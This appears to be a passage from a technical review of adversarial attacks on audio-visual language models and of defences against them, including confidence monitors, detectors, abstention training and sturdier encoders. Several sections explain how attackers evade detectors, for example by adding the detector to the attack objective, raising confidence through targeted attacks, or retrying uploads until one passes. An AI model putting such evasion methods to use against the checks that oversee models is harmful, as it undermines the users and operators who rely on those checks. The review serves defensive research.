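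Locating a conflict was harder still. The overlap score is the time shared by the model's interval and the true interval, divided by the total time the two cover. If a conflict lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model reports seconds 15 to 25, they share 5 seconds out of 15, for a score of 33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 26.2%, so a user who went to the interval it reported would often find little of the conflict there.

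Some conflicts in AVID are also debatable. Editors do put sad music over cheerful pictures, so a viewer could reasonably see nothing wrong. Three annotators labelled samples independently, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa above 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two people answering a balanced yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.75 means they agree on 87.5% of the clips. So a model can't be expected to reach 100%, but unclear cases explain only part of the gap between Gemini's score and a perfect one.

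Two features of the test's design may have helped the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro selected the passages to alter and the kind of conflict to add, subject to human review, so the conflicts may be ones it recognises easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly as well, which suggests that any such advantage is small or shared by both versions. The researchers also separated voices from background, shifted pitch and generated new speech, which left traces of editing. A model might use these traces to identify altered clips without comparing sound and pictures. Testing the models on the soundtracks alone would show how much the traces help.

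AVID measures whether a model can find a conflict when asked to look for one. It doesn't show whether the model would mention the conflict while answering an ordinary question, or decline to answer because of it. GPT-4o's results in AVTrustBench, with and without an instruction, suggest that unprompted objections could be much rarer. But GPT-4o is an older model, and AVID doesn't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same weakness.

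### Conflict and forgery

A model that can spot conflicting sound can't necessarily tell a synthetic clip from a real one. A cloned voice of a director ordering a bank transfer may come with no video to conflict with, and a good fake video has lips that fit its words. Conversely, a real holiday film with the wrong music has a conflict but no synthetic footage. AVID includes synthetic speech, such as new words in a clone of the speaker's voice, but the models' task was to judge whether the sound fitted the scene, not whether a machine had produced it, so their scores aren't detection rates for fakes. A deepfake detector, in turn, won't necessarily spot a conflict. Chen and colleagues point out that a detector can do well on collections of deepfakes by finding flaws in a single track, such as a badly blended face or unnatural frequencies. Such a detector might catch the cloned director and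 still accept a fire engine that sounds like the sea, if both the pictures and the sound are real recordings.

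## Whether confidence or a detector reveals a perturbation

VideoLLaMA 2 was almost as confident in its wrong answers under attack as it had been in its right ones. The combined attack by Hussain and colleagues changed 96.03% of the model's correct answers on AVQA, but mean confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. They conclude that monitoring the model's uncertainty would be a poor way to detect the attack, and they may well be right, but two averages aren't enough to establish it.

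### The confidence measurements

They calculate the confidence of a reply with $n$ tokens, given the input $x$, as

$$\text{confidence} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

This confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the reciprocal of perplexity, so a confidence of 0.85 is the same as a perplexity of 1.18. The table here shows mean confidence with clean and attacked sound, for successful attacks only. The preprint's column headings for Music-AVQA appear to be swapped, since they don't match the differences printed beside them, so the table here follows the differences.

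| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six combined | 0.930 → 0.850 | 0.855 → 0.750 | 0.650 → 0.642 |
| Change the encoder's output | 0.930 → 0.800 | 0.823 → 0.741 | 0.660 → 0.650 |
| Raise attention to audio | 0.935 → 0.712 | 0.813 → 0.770 | 0.650 → 0.660 |
| Lower attention to video | 0.935 → 0.838 | 0.798 → 0.765 | 0.650 → 0.660 |
| Scramble attention | 0.798 → 0.713 | 0.816 → 0.770 | 0.650 → 0.650 |
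| Change the inner vectors | 0.930 → 0.822 | 0.800 → 0.737 | 0.640 → 0.650 |
| Lower the correct answer's probability | 0.816 → 0.756 | 0.818 → 0.752 | 0.650 → 0.640 |

On AVQA, confidence fell under every attack, but the size of the drop was a poor indicator of how many correct answers changed. Raising attention to audio lowered confidence the most, by 0.22, and changed 56% of the correct answers. The combined attack changed far more of them but lowered confidence by only 0.08.

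On AVSD, where the model writes descriptions, confidence moved by 0.01 at most. This may be partly due to the confidence formula. Suppose a description has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, and the attack lowers the probability of one decisive word to 0.2. The confidence of the whole description falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, whereas the confidence of an answer consisting of just that word would fall to 0.2.

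The clean averages on AVQA range from 0.798 to 0.935 even though every row uses the same model, probably because each row covers only the clips on which that attack succeeded. This selection also leaves out every clip that the model got wrong before the attack, which is about a fifth of Music-AVQA. A model is usually less confident when it gets a clean clip wrong, so a monitor in real use would probably find a smaller gap between clean and attacked clips than the table shows.

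### Why two averages aren't enough

Average confidences of 0.93 on clean inputs and 0.85 on attacked ones can come from very different sets of answers. If every clean answer had a confidence between 0.92 and 0.94, and every attacked one between 0.84 and 0.86, a threshold of 0.89 would catch every attack with no false abstentions.

Suppose instead that 90% of the clean answers have a confidence of 0.98 and 10% have 0.48, while 74% of the attacked answers have 0.98 and 26% have 0.48. The averages are again 0.93 and 0.85. A threshold between the two values would catch 26% of the attacks and cause false abstentions on 10% of the clean clips. To keep false abstentions at 1%, the system could decline only a random tenth of the low-confidence answers, which would catch 2.6% of the attacks.

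The averages do set one limit. If a share $q$ of the attacked answers had a confidence of 0.7 or less, each of them would fall short of 1 by at least 0.3. The average shortfall under the combined attack is 0.15, so

$$0.3\,q \le 0.15, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q \le 0.5.$$

Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.7 when an abstention is penalized 0.3 times as much as an error. That threshold would therefore let through at least half of the wrong answers, or at least a third for the encoder attack. A stricter threshold might catch more, but the averages don't show how many correct answers it would also reject.

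To settle whether confidence reveals a perturbation, researchers would have to publish the distributions of confidence for clean and perturbed inputs, or at least one detection rate with its false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends reporting the share of attacks that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. Even at that rate, most alarms are false if attacks are rare. Such a figure exists for the transcription attack on Qwen2-Audio (63% for the louder noise), because the perplexity threshold used to detect it is a confidence threshold. But low confidence counted as a success for that attack, so there was no reason to hide it.

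### Other signs of doubt

Confidence depends only on the probability of the token that the model produced, while entropy depends on the whole distribution. Suppose "violin" has a probability of 0.6. If "guitar" has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms), which suggests a choice between two instruments. If forty other words have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.15, which suggests that the model can barely identify the sound.

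A monitor can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This adds little for a one-word answer, since repeated random draws only estimate probabilities that the model has already computed. It is more useful for longer answers, because "a violin" and "someone is playing the violin" use different tokens but agree in meaning. A method called semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), an empirical study of uncertainty estimation in audio-aware language models, cites it among other methods.

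Varying the input between runs can add information that repeated sampling can't. Chen and colleagues varied it by hiding some audio tokens, and detected AudioHijack with moderate success. Detection improved when they hid fewer tokens. They attribute this to the models' overconfidence in the attacked audio, which weakened the effect of hiding parts of it.

Under a targeted attack, the model's stated certainty, such as "I'm 90% sure", is the least trustworthy sign, because an attacker who controls the reply can presumably make the model output "I'm certain that the audio is empty". Asking the model about its own reply did little better. Voxtral-Mini's self-check missed most of the attacks.

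A probe of the model's internal activations doesn't depend on what the model writes. The best detector Chen and colleagues tried, an attention classifier, was such a probe. It worked because the attacked recordings shifted the attention weights in a consistent way.

Chen and colleagues conclude that defences based on the prompt, the reply or the output probabilities are ineffective against AudioHijack because the attack produces high-confidence replies. Any targeted attack minimises the negative log-probability of a chosen reply, which raises the quantity that Hussain and colleagues call confidence. For a ten-token reply, a total loss of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of 0.99. Hussain and colleagues' own attacks were untargeted and included no term that rewards confidence, so they did nothing to prevent the 0.08 fall in confidence. An attacker who wanted a confident error could target a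 specific wrong answer, such as "violin", rather than any answer other than "guitar".

### The argument against relying on detection

The same reasoning extends to detectors in general. The argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker knows which detector is in use.
2. The attacker can add the detector's score to the objective of the attack.
3. Some perturbation within the budget both misleads the model and satisfies the detector.

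If all three hold, the attacker can find perturbations that the detector accepts, so a good detection rate against today's attacks doesn't guarantee a good rate against future ones. Carlini and Wagner tested this on ten detectors from seven papers. Their method of building attacks carries over to language models that take in sound, but their numbers don't, because they used small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

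### How much the attacker has to know

Some detectors failed even against an attacker who didn't know they existed. Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors with their own attack, which is stronger than those most of the developers had used, and found six much less effective than claimed. One of the six, a small network attached to the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean images.

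Another detector worked on MNIST digits because the attacks happened to slightly change the pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always zero. On photographs, which have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. A detector trained on the perturbations of Hussain and colleagues could fail in a similar way, because all of those perturbations started from the same recording of ringing bells. It might learn to recognise bells, and so flag harmless recordings of church bells and miss a perturbation that started from a drum.

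An attacker can sometimes fool a detector without access to it. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended model on each half, and attacked one using only the other. When the defence was an extra "adversarial" class in the classifier, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against undefended models, with perturbations only 4% larger. Knowing the type of detector and how its developers trained it was enough, at least for small classifiers trained on similar data.

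### Adding the detector to the objective

The basic recipe is to look for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_{\text{det}}(x')\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The loss $\ell$ falls as the model's output gets closer to the attacker's chosen wrong answer, and $\ell_{\text{det}}$ falls to zero once the detector accepts the input. The constant $c$ weights these two losses relative to the size of the change.

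To attack detectors that are separate networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the detector and classifier into one classifier, which has the original classes plus one called "adversarial". The score for "adversarial" is the original classifier's highest score multiplied by one plus the detector's score. Suppose the original classifier gives "violin" a score of 6 and "guitar" a score of 4. If the detector's score is +0.5, "adversarial" has the highest score, at 1.5 × 6 = 9. If the attacker can lower the detector's score to −0.5, "adversarial" gets only 3, and "violin" has the highest score. An ordinary attack on the merged classifier can therefore evade the detector by making "violin" the highest-scoring class.

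The table shows results for detectors that resemble the signals of doubt above. The size of the change is its Euclidean length, averaged over images.

| What the detector examines | Images | Caught when the attacker was unaware of it | Size of the change, undefended → evading the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The image, through a second network | Digits | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| The classifier's inner layers | Photographs | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
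| How typical the last hidden layer's vector is | Digits | Most, with no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | Digits | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | Photographs | 95% | About five times larger, at 1.1 |

The detector based on randomised runs was the hardest to evade. It uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units, and flags an image if the outputs vary too much over about thirty runs. The first attempt to evade it failed because the merged objective's gradients were hard to use, and the detector caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random selections and looked for one image that all the resulting networks would misclassify in the same way. This succeeded 98% of the time, which showed that the first attempt had made the detector look more robust than it was.

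So the second premise holds for all ten detectors, but only after some work on the attack's objective. That work looks manageable for the signals a monitor could take from a language model. Confidence needs no separate term in a targeted attack. A linear probe is a single weighted sum of internal values, so it is easy to include. Disagreement between samples has no simple gradient, since the model picks tokens at random, but the attacker can make one answer so probable that nearly every sample contains it. The evidence from audio is more mixed, since the attention classifier still caught most attacks after Chen and colleagues adapted AudioHijack to it. But they tried only one adjustment, and the dropout result is a reason not to rely too much on this finding.

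### Whether the budget leaves room

Evading detection made the perturbations larger. On digits this sometimes made them visible, and people could begin to notice the changes at sizes of 3.7 or 3.8. On photographs, all of them stayed imperceptible. A ten-second recording has 160,000 samples, compared with 3,072 values in one of these photographs, so an attacker perturbing a single recording presumably has even more freedom to evade detection imperceptibly. A universal perturbation allows less freedom, because the same sound has to evade the detector on every clip.

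Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason to doubt that detection is easier than robust classification. Suppose a detector accepts clean inputs and classifies them correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies any input changed by up to $\varepsilon$. Tramèr proves that such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects inputs and withstands every change up to $\varepsilon/2$.

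If the detector accepts the input, the constructed classifier returns the answer for that input. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ for one the detector accepts and returns the answer for that one.

For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, with a clean guitar clip at 0 and $\varepsilon = 2$. An attacker moves the clip to 0.9, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from −0.1 to 1.9 for an input the detector accepts. It will find one, because the clean clip at 0 is in that range. Any input it finds is within 2 of the clean clip, where the detector never accepts a wrong answer, so the classifier returns "guitar".

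The search would take far too long with a large neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr knows of no way to use extra computing time to gain this kind of robustness. A strong claim about detection therefore deserves as much doubt as the matching claim about classification under perturbations half as large.

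Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier much better than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to reach 75% at a budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier that reaches 75% at 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that budget. Most of these claims were based on tests against fixed attacks, and later work broke many of the detectors. When researchers proved robustness mathematically, the detector and classifier results agreed. The best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

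The theorem supports the third premise but doesn't prove it. It doesn't rule out a robust detector, and shows only that building one would be nearly as hard as building a model that answers correctly despite the perturbation. It also doesn't cover every attack, because it requires a measure of size under which two changes of $\varepsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\varepsilon$. The cap on each sample that Hussain and colleagues use has this property, but visible patches have no obvious measure that does, and the same may be true of AudioHijack's artificial echo. Finally, the theorem concerns an attacker who picks the worst change for each input, so it doesn't rule out an easier detector meant to catch only universal perturbations.

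### Corrupting confidence without changing the answer

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes such an attack on image classifiers. The attack perturbs an image to lower the model's confidence if its answer is right, or to raise that confidence if its answer is wrong. If the perturbation changes the answer, the attack tries a smaller one.

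Suppose a model correctly answers "guitar" about one clip with a confidence of 0.80, and wrongly answers "violin" about another with a confidence of 0.60. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.7, it gives the correct answer and withholds the wrong one. If an attacker lowers the first confidence to 0.65 and raises the second to 0.75, the model withholds the correct answer and gives the wrong one. Its preferred answers haven't changed, so monitoring its accuracy without the threshold won't reveal the attack.

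Very small changes to the input are enough to distort a model's confidence, because they don't have to change its predicted class. Under the strongest attack Galil and El-Yaniv tested on the classifier EfficientNet, about 20% of the model's most confident answers were wrong. In one of their examples, the model became more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that a real tank was one.

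Researchers report successful attacks on dropout, on the averaged output of several networks, and on SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide when to abstain. For SelectiveNet, attacking ordinary confidence worked better than attacking the abstention output directly. If a language model were given its own abstention signal, an attacker might likewise be able to disrupt it through the features it shares with the answer.

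The attack requires the attacker to know the correct answer to each input. This is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to disrupt thousands of images, but no obstacle for someone who uploads a single video and knows what is in it.

### Attackers without weights, and sound in a room

One objection to this argument is that most attackers can't compute these gradients, because they don't have the weights of the model or the detector. The limited transfer that Hussain and colleagues found supports this objection, although their test was weak. But Chen and colleagues were able to attack commercial models by using open versions and shared encoders. Galil and El-Yaniv also have a version of their attack for attackers without the weights, which takes the gradient from a group of other networks and queries the target only for its answer.

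A secret detector would give an attacker a second unknown, but the secrecy may not last. If users can see when the system has flagged a recording, an attacker can upload variants until one passes. To prevent this, a service could limit the number of attempts or show flags only to its own staff, though showing them only to staff would not help the user.

Randomness may hinder attackers more than secrecy does. Carlini and Wagner found that evading the dropout detector was nearly as hard as making a perturbation transfer to an unknown model, since in both cases the attacker has to succeed on networks they can't inspect. They considered randomness the most promising direction for further work. Even so, perturbations made to evade the detector also fooled a second defended model for digits 90% of the time, and 98% when made 15% larger.

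A second reply is that physical playback alters a perturbation before it reaches the model. The attacks by Hussain and colleagues survived simulated room echo. But a perturbation played in a room must survive the room, mislead the model and pass the detector all at once, and success at two of these doesn't guarantee the third.

Echo and noise from the room also make detection harder, because a detector has to accept ordinary recordings with the same distortion and so can't treat it as evidence of an attack. They don't protect against someone who uploads a file, since the file reaches the model without being played in a room.

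### Guarantees for classifiers that abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the most optimistic answer, a proof that a classifier allowed to abstain can keep its error rate low on test examples chosen by an attacker. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, knows the system fully and can change the examples by any amount. The classifier also seldom abstains on examples from the same source as its training data.

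A toy case shows how abstaining makes this possible. Suppose a system must learn which pitches an instrument can play, and they form a single unbroken range. In the training examples, every pitch from 200 to 800 hertz was playable, and none below 150 or above 1,000 was. Pitches between 150 and 200 or between 800 and 1,000 are undecided, because some ranges that fit all the examples include them and others don't. If the system abstains in these two gaps, it makes no errors, whichever pitches an attacker submits. It will also seldom abstain on ordinary recordings, because if pitches in the gaps were common, the training examples would probably have included some.

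The proof relies on assumptions that an audio-visual language model doesn't usefully meet. It requires the true rule to belong to a class of bounded VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that rules from the class can label in every possible way. For ranges on a line, the VC dimension is two, because any range that includes the first and third of three points also includes the second. For a network with billions of weights, it is very large, and such guarantees require more training data as the dimension grows.

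The learner also has to find the rule that best fits its data, which is easy for ranges, but nobody knows how to guarantee it for large networks. In the main version of the result, the learner receives the whole batch of test examples, without their answers, before it decides where to abstain. That could work for a company that screens a day's uploads overnight, but not for an assistant in a live meeting. Goldwasser and colleagues also give guarantees for a setting in which the classifier has to generalise to new examples, so the need for the whole batch in advance may be the easiest of these conditions to relax.

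Goldwasser and colleagues' result is compatible with Tramèr's because they let the learner adjust to the test examples after the attacker has picked them. Tramèr's reduction applies to a detector that its developers fix before the attack.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee of few abstentions applies only to ordinary inputs. The classifier may reject a perturbed guitar clip even though a listener could still name the instrument. An attacker could no longer mislead such a system often, but could still make it decline to answer about any recording they can perturb.

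## Defences: training to abstain, sturdier encoders and consistency checks

Developers can train a model to decline when the input doesn't support an answer, make its encoder sturdy enough to withstand a perturbation, or try to remove the perturbation. Abstaining is the best possible result when someone has swapped or deleted the evidence. But if a clip of a guitar has only a small perturbation, the model should still answer "guitar", which requires withstanding or removing the perturbation.

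### CAVPref: preference training with swapped sound

Alongside AVTrustBench, their benchmark of swapped tracks, missing tracks and unsuitable answer options, Chowdhury and colleagues propose a training method called CAVPref. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and measures how much training has raised the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $q$, given the video $V$ and the sound $A$:

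$$r(y \mid V, A) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid V, A, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid V, A, q)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability in the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability in the frozen copy. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, ordinary preference training raises

$$\mathcal{L}^y = \log \sigma\big(\beta_y\,[\,r(y_w \mid V, A) - r(y_l \mid V, A)\,]\big),$$

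where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta_y$ scales the difference.

A model can do well on this objective without listening. If "None of the above" is often the preferred answer, the model can learn to favour it from the question and the options alone. CAVPref therefore adds a term that keeps the answer fixed and changes the sound:

$$\mathcal{L}^A = \log \sigma\big(\beta_A\,[\,r(y_w \mid V_w, A_w) - r(y_w \mid V_w, A_l)\,]\big)$$

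$A_w$ is the preferred input, which the paper calls the correct audio, and $A_l$ is the incorrect audio. A third term does the same for video. The audio term applies only to items with swapped or missing sound.

Suppose that, for the fire engine and the question "Is the siren on?", the frozen copy gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 with the real siren and 0.5 with the sea waves. Training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, which ties "yes" more closely to the siren. The difference in brackets is then $\log(0.8/0.6) - \log(0.2/0.5) \approx 1.2$, and with $\beta_A = 0.5$ the term rises from −0.69 to −0.44.

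The equations don't make clear what $y_w$ and $A_w$ stand for in this term. The same $y_w$ appears in every term, and the benchmark's right answer for a clip with the wrong sound is "None of the above". If $y_w$ meant that here and $A_w$ were the matched sound, training would push the model to choose "None of the above" more for intact clips than for altered ones. The method makes sense if $y_w$ in this term is the answer to the intact clip, or if $A_w$, the "correct" sound, is whichever one makes $y_w$ right. The results below suggest that the code does one of these.

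The scale $\beta$ differs from pair to pair. Chowdhury and colleagues score how well each sound fits the pictures, take the difference $\Delta S$ between the two scores, rescale it within the batch, and set $\beta = 0.9\,\Delta S + 0.1$. A blatant mismatch gets a $\beta$ near 1 and a subtle one a $\beta$ near 0.1, so at the start of training the blatant pair pushes the model about ten times as hard. This may be related to one of the failures they report, in which trained models accept a clip that shows a violin but plays the sound of a viola.

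### The worst-case weighting

Some types of question are rare in the training data, and a model can reach a low average loss while doing badly on them. CAVPref is meant to prevent this by minimising the worst average loss over all data distributions close to the real one, which should shift weight to the pairs that the model handles badly. The paper reduces this to

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\mathcal{L}/\lambda}\big],$$

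where $\mathcal{L}$ is one of the terms above and $\lambda$ controls how uneven the weights are.

As printed, the formula seems to do the opposite. Each $\mathcal{L}$ is a log-probability, so it is high for pairs that the model already gets right, and the exponential gives these the most weight. With $\lambda = 1$, a pair at $\sigma = 0.9$ gets nine times the weight of a pair at $\sigma = 0.1$. A worst-case objective would need $e^{-\mathcal{L}/\lambda}$, which reverses the ratio. The paper's pseudocode has the same sign as the formula, so a misprint seems less likely. The weighting did improve the scores, but perhaps not for the reason the paper gives.

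### What CAVPref achieved

The table shows the percentage of correct responses for VideoLLaMA 2. Supervised fine-tuning trains only on the right answers, without rejected ones.

| What is wrong | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | CAVPref without the weighting | CAVPref |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right option missing | 20.38 | 25.68 | 35.82 | 36.11 | 41.45 |
| All options irrelevant | 34.06 | 39.91 | 48.64 | 48.95 | 53.61 |
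| Video swapped | 26.27 | 35.27 | 36.53 | 48.65 | 54.83 |
| Sound swapped | 23.83 | 31.18 | 32.16 | 46.51 | 53.57 |
| Video missing | 47.64 | 52.92 | 53.86 | 65.42 | 69.81 |
| Sound missing | 43.80 | 48.52 | 49.91 | 64.77 | 69.12 |

CAVPref without the weighting does 14 points better than DPO when the sound is swapped, but no better when only the options are at fault. This pattern supports the idea behind the extra terms, because a method that only made the model more willing to pick "None of the above" should have gained about as much on faulty options. Other models improved too, though the weaker ones still scored low. PandaGPT, for example, went from 13.47% to 29.23% on swapped sound.

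It is harder to say whether the trained model can tell altered clips from intact ones, because the correct response to every item in these six tasks is to object. Chowdhury and colleagues report neither a false-abstention rate nor accuracy on the unaltered AVQA clips. If false abstentions on intact clips had risen from 5% to 35%, for example, the gap in abstention rates between altered and intact clips would be about 19 points, the same as before training, and the additional objections would not help distinguish the two.

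Some indirect evidence suggests that training did not make VideoLLaMA 2 object to everything. After training, its score rose from 34.10% to 42.38% on MVBench, a collection of 20 ordinary video tasks, and it improved on all three parts of another benchmark, Video-Bench. On the AVTrustBench task about the order of two joined clips, where one option is right, it rose from 36.45% to 53.06%. But the sample questions for the joined clips don't offer "None of the above", so the model has little opportunity to abstain wrongly, and the other two benchmarks focus on video.

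The starting scores come from the setting where the model may reject the options, so the table doesn't show how often the trained model objects unprompted. The training and test items are also made the same way, by swapping in tracks from a hand-made list of unrelated things, whereas an editor trying to deceive someone would choose a sound that fits better.

Researchers have tried related kinds of training to stop models from inventing sights and sounds. *OmniDPO* (2025) describes preference terms for each modality and a training set of 10,000 samples. According to *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026), OmniDPO adds noise to one track and trains the model to prefer a response given the clean input over one given the noisy input. The later paper argues that a noisy soundtrack still fits the video, so it uses the sound of another clip instead.

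The noisy version may be poor training for adversarial perturbations, because a noisy guitar recording is still a guitar recording and the model should say so. All these methods make answers depend more on the sound, which is useful when the sound has not been tampered with. It could also give an attacker who controls the soundtrack more influence over the answer, although nobody seems to have measured this.

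### Training on unanswerable questions

False abstention is much better documented in work on video without sound. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, left the clips unaltered and asked questions that couldn't be answered from them. In one example, a model correctly says that a video contains no cat, but names a breed when asked what breed the cat is.

The training data came from descriptions of clips, each altered by changing one object, attribute or relation. GPT-4 wrote a question based on each false description and an answer explaining why the question can't be answered from the clip. Three video models were trained on 30,000 of these questions and 30,000 answerable ones, then tested on 300 of each. The first column of figures covers unanswerable questions that the model failed to decline before training, and the second covers answerable questions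 that it previously got right.

| Model | Training | Unanswerable, now declined | Previously correct, now declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video-LLaVA | Supervised fine-tuning | 66% | 50% |
| Video-LLaVA | DPO | 59% | 14% |
| VideoChat2 | Supervised fine-tuning | 85% | 25% |
| VideoChat2 | DPO | 71% | 9% |
| VLM-RLAIF | Supervised fine-tuning | 67% | 10% |
| VLM-RLAIF | DPO | 64% | 8% |

DPO caused fewer false abstentions on all three models, but also fewer correct ones. The worst false-abstention figure, 50%, is doubtful. The paper's accuracies imply that Video-LLaVA answered about 48% of the answerable questions correctly before fine-tuning and 52% after it. If it had lost half of its earlier correct answers, it could only have improved by correctly answering more than half of the questions it used to get wrong.

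The last column also leaves out answerable questions that the model used to get wrong. Declining to answer those may be an improvement, since an abstention usually harms the user less than an error.

Yoon and colleagues found that an instruction alone had almost no effect. Told to say so when a question couldn't be answered from the video, VLM-RLAIF declined 6% of the unanswerable questions, and LLaVA-Video, a far larger model with 72 billion parameters, declined 7%. In AVTrustBench, by contrast, permission to reject the options raised GPT-4o's score on missing sound from 8% to 49%. The two tests used different models and different tasks, and picking "None of the above" from a list is probably easier than volunteering an objection in an open reply.

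They also tried splitting each question into simpler ones, such as "Is there a cat in the video?", and declining to answer if the model said "no" to any of them. This needs no training and helped somewhat, but it cost six times as much to evaluate and did worse than the trained models. It would be a poor defence against a perturbation, because an attack that makes a guitar sound like a violin to the model will also make it answer "Is there a violin?" incorrectly.

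The trained models did less well on questions from another source. The DPO version of VLM-RLAIF declined 43% of 100 unanswerable questions that people wrote about clips from a different collection, compared with 64% on the original test, and its false abstentions rose from 8% to 14%. Video-LLaVA's correct abstentions fell from 59% to 40%. Both models lost about a third of their correct abstentions when the question style changed, so there is little reason to expect them to recognise a perturbation that was absent from their training.

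### Would abstention training help against a perturbation?

Neither Chowdhury and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues report a test with optimised perturbations, let alone an adaptive attack. Their results show that training can make models object more often to bad questions and swapped tracks, but not how the same models would respond to a perturbed recording.

CAVPref might help when a perturbation makes the encoder produce vectors typical of a violin while the pictures show a guitar. The language model's input then closely resembles a mismatched clip, and a model trained to flag such clips might flag this one too. Many perturbations won't create this kind of mismatch. The encoder attack by Hussain and colleagues pushes the vectors away from those of the original without aiming at any other sound, and the resulting vectors may not resemble anything in the training data.

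An attacker who knows about the training can also lower the probability of "None of the above" by adding it to the loss. This step is unnecessary in a targeted attack, because raising the probability of the chosen reply lowers that of every other reply, including objections. This would be easy to test on an open model such as VideoLLaMA 2, before and after training.

### Encoders that learn from perturbed images

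Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by running them during training. For each example, the developer searches for a damaging perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to give the right answer $y$ anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner search is projected gradient descent, usually limited to a few steps because it has to run again for every batch. Malik and colleagues used three steps and a budget of 4/255 to train LLaVA, the image model whose accuracy fell to zero under their strongest attack.

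A comparison of encoders showed that most of LLaVA's weakness came from CLIP. The further results show which remedies work and their drawbacks. Caption scores are CIDEr averages over two datasets, and question scores are percent accuracy over four datasets. "Attacked" means under the ensemble attack at 8/255.

| Image encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
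| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Standard CLIP, adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Encoder pretrained on perturbed images | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same encoder, adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Adversarial training made everything worse for LLaVA with standard CLIP, but it helped when the encoder was sturdy. By default, this training updates the language model and the adapter but not the encoder. With standard CLIP, the perturbed vectors probably no longer contain the information the language model needs, so it can only learn to guess from the question, and it then guesses on clean images too.

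FARE is a version of CLIP trained on perturbed images to keep its output close to the original's. It can therefore replace CLIP in an existing model, but staying close to the original limits how much the encoder can change. The encoder in the last two rows doesn't have that limit. It was trained on perturbed images and their captions at web scale, and Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA to use it.

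They conclude that captions were the critical factor, because an encoder trained only on perturbed photographs with category labels did badly, with an average caption score of 7.3 under attack. But that encoder was also smaller and had seen far less data. The experiments didn't include an encoder trained on unlabelled or categorised images at web scale, so they can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the amount of data.

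The defences moderately reduce accuracy on clean images. Question-answering accuracy falls by 2.7 points with the sturdy encoder, and by 5.2 points when adversarial training is added. Accuracy falls more on questions about text in images, from 42.86% to 38.98% with the encoder alone. A larger encoder of the same kind brings it back to 42.26% but needs more computation.

Even this moderate loss of accuracy on clean images outweighs the benefit if attacks are rare. The sturdy encoder has higher average accuracy than standard CLIP only if more than about 9% of the images carry an attack of this strength. For adversarial training of LLaVA, the threshold is about 15%. A service that handles holiday photos would lose accuracy by switching, while one that screens uploads from people trying to evade it might gain a lot.

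This defence has had the most serious test of those described here, because the attacker had full access to each defended model and computed the perturbations on it. An adaptive attack requires this when there is no separate detector to evade. Other attack methods gave similar results. Attempts to force a chosen caption nearly always succeeded against standard CLIP but mostly failed against the defended models. Still, the best model reached only 30.2% accuracy on the attacked questions, and the researchers didn't count how often it declined to answer.

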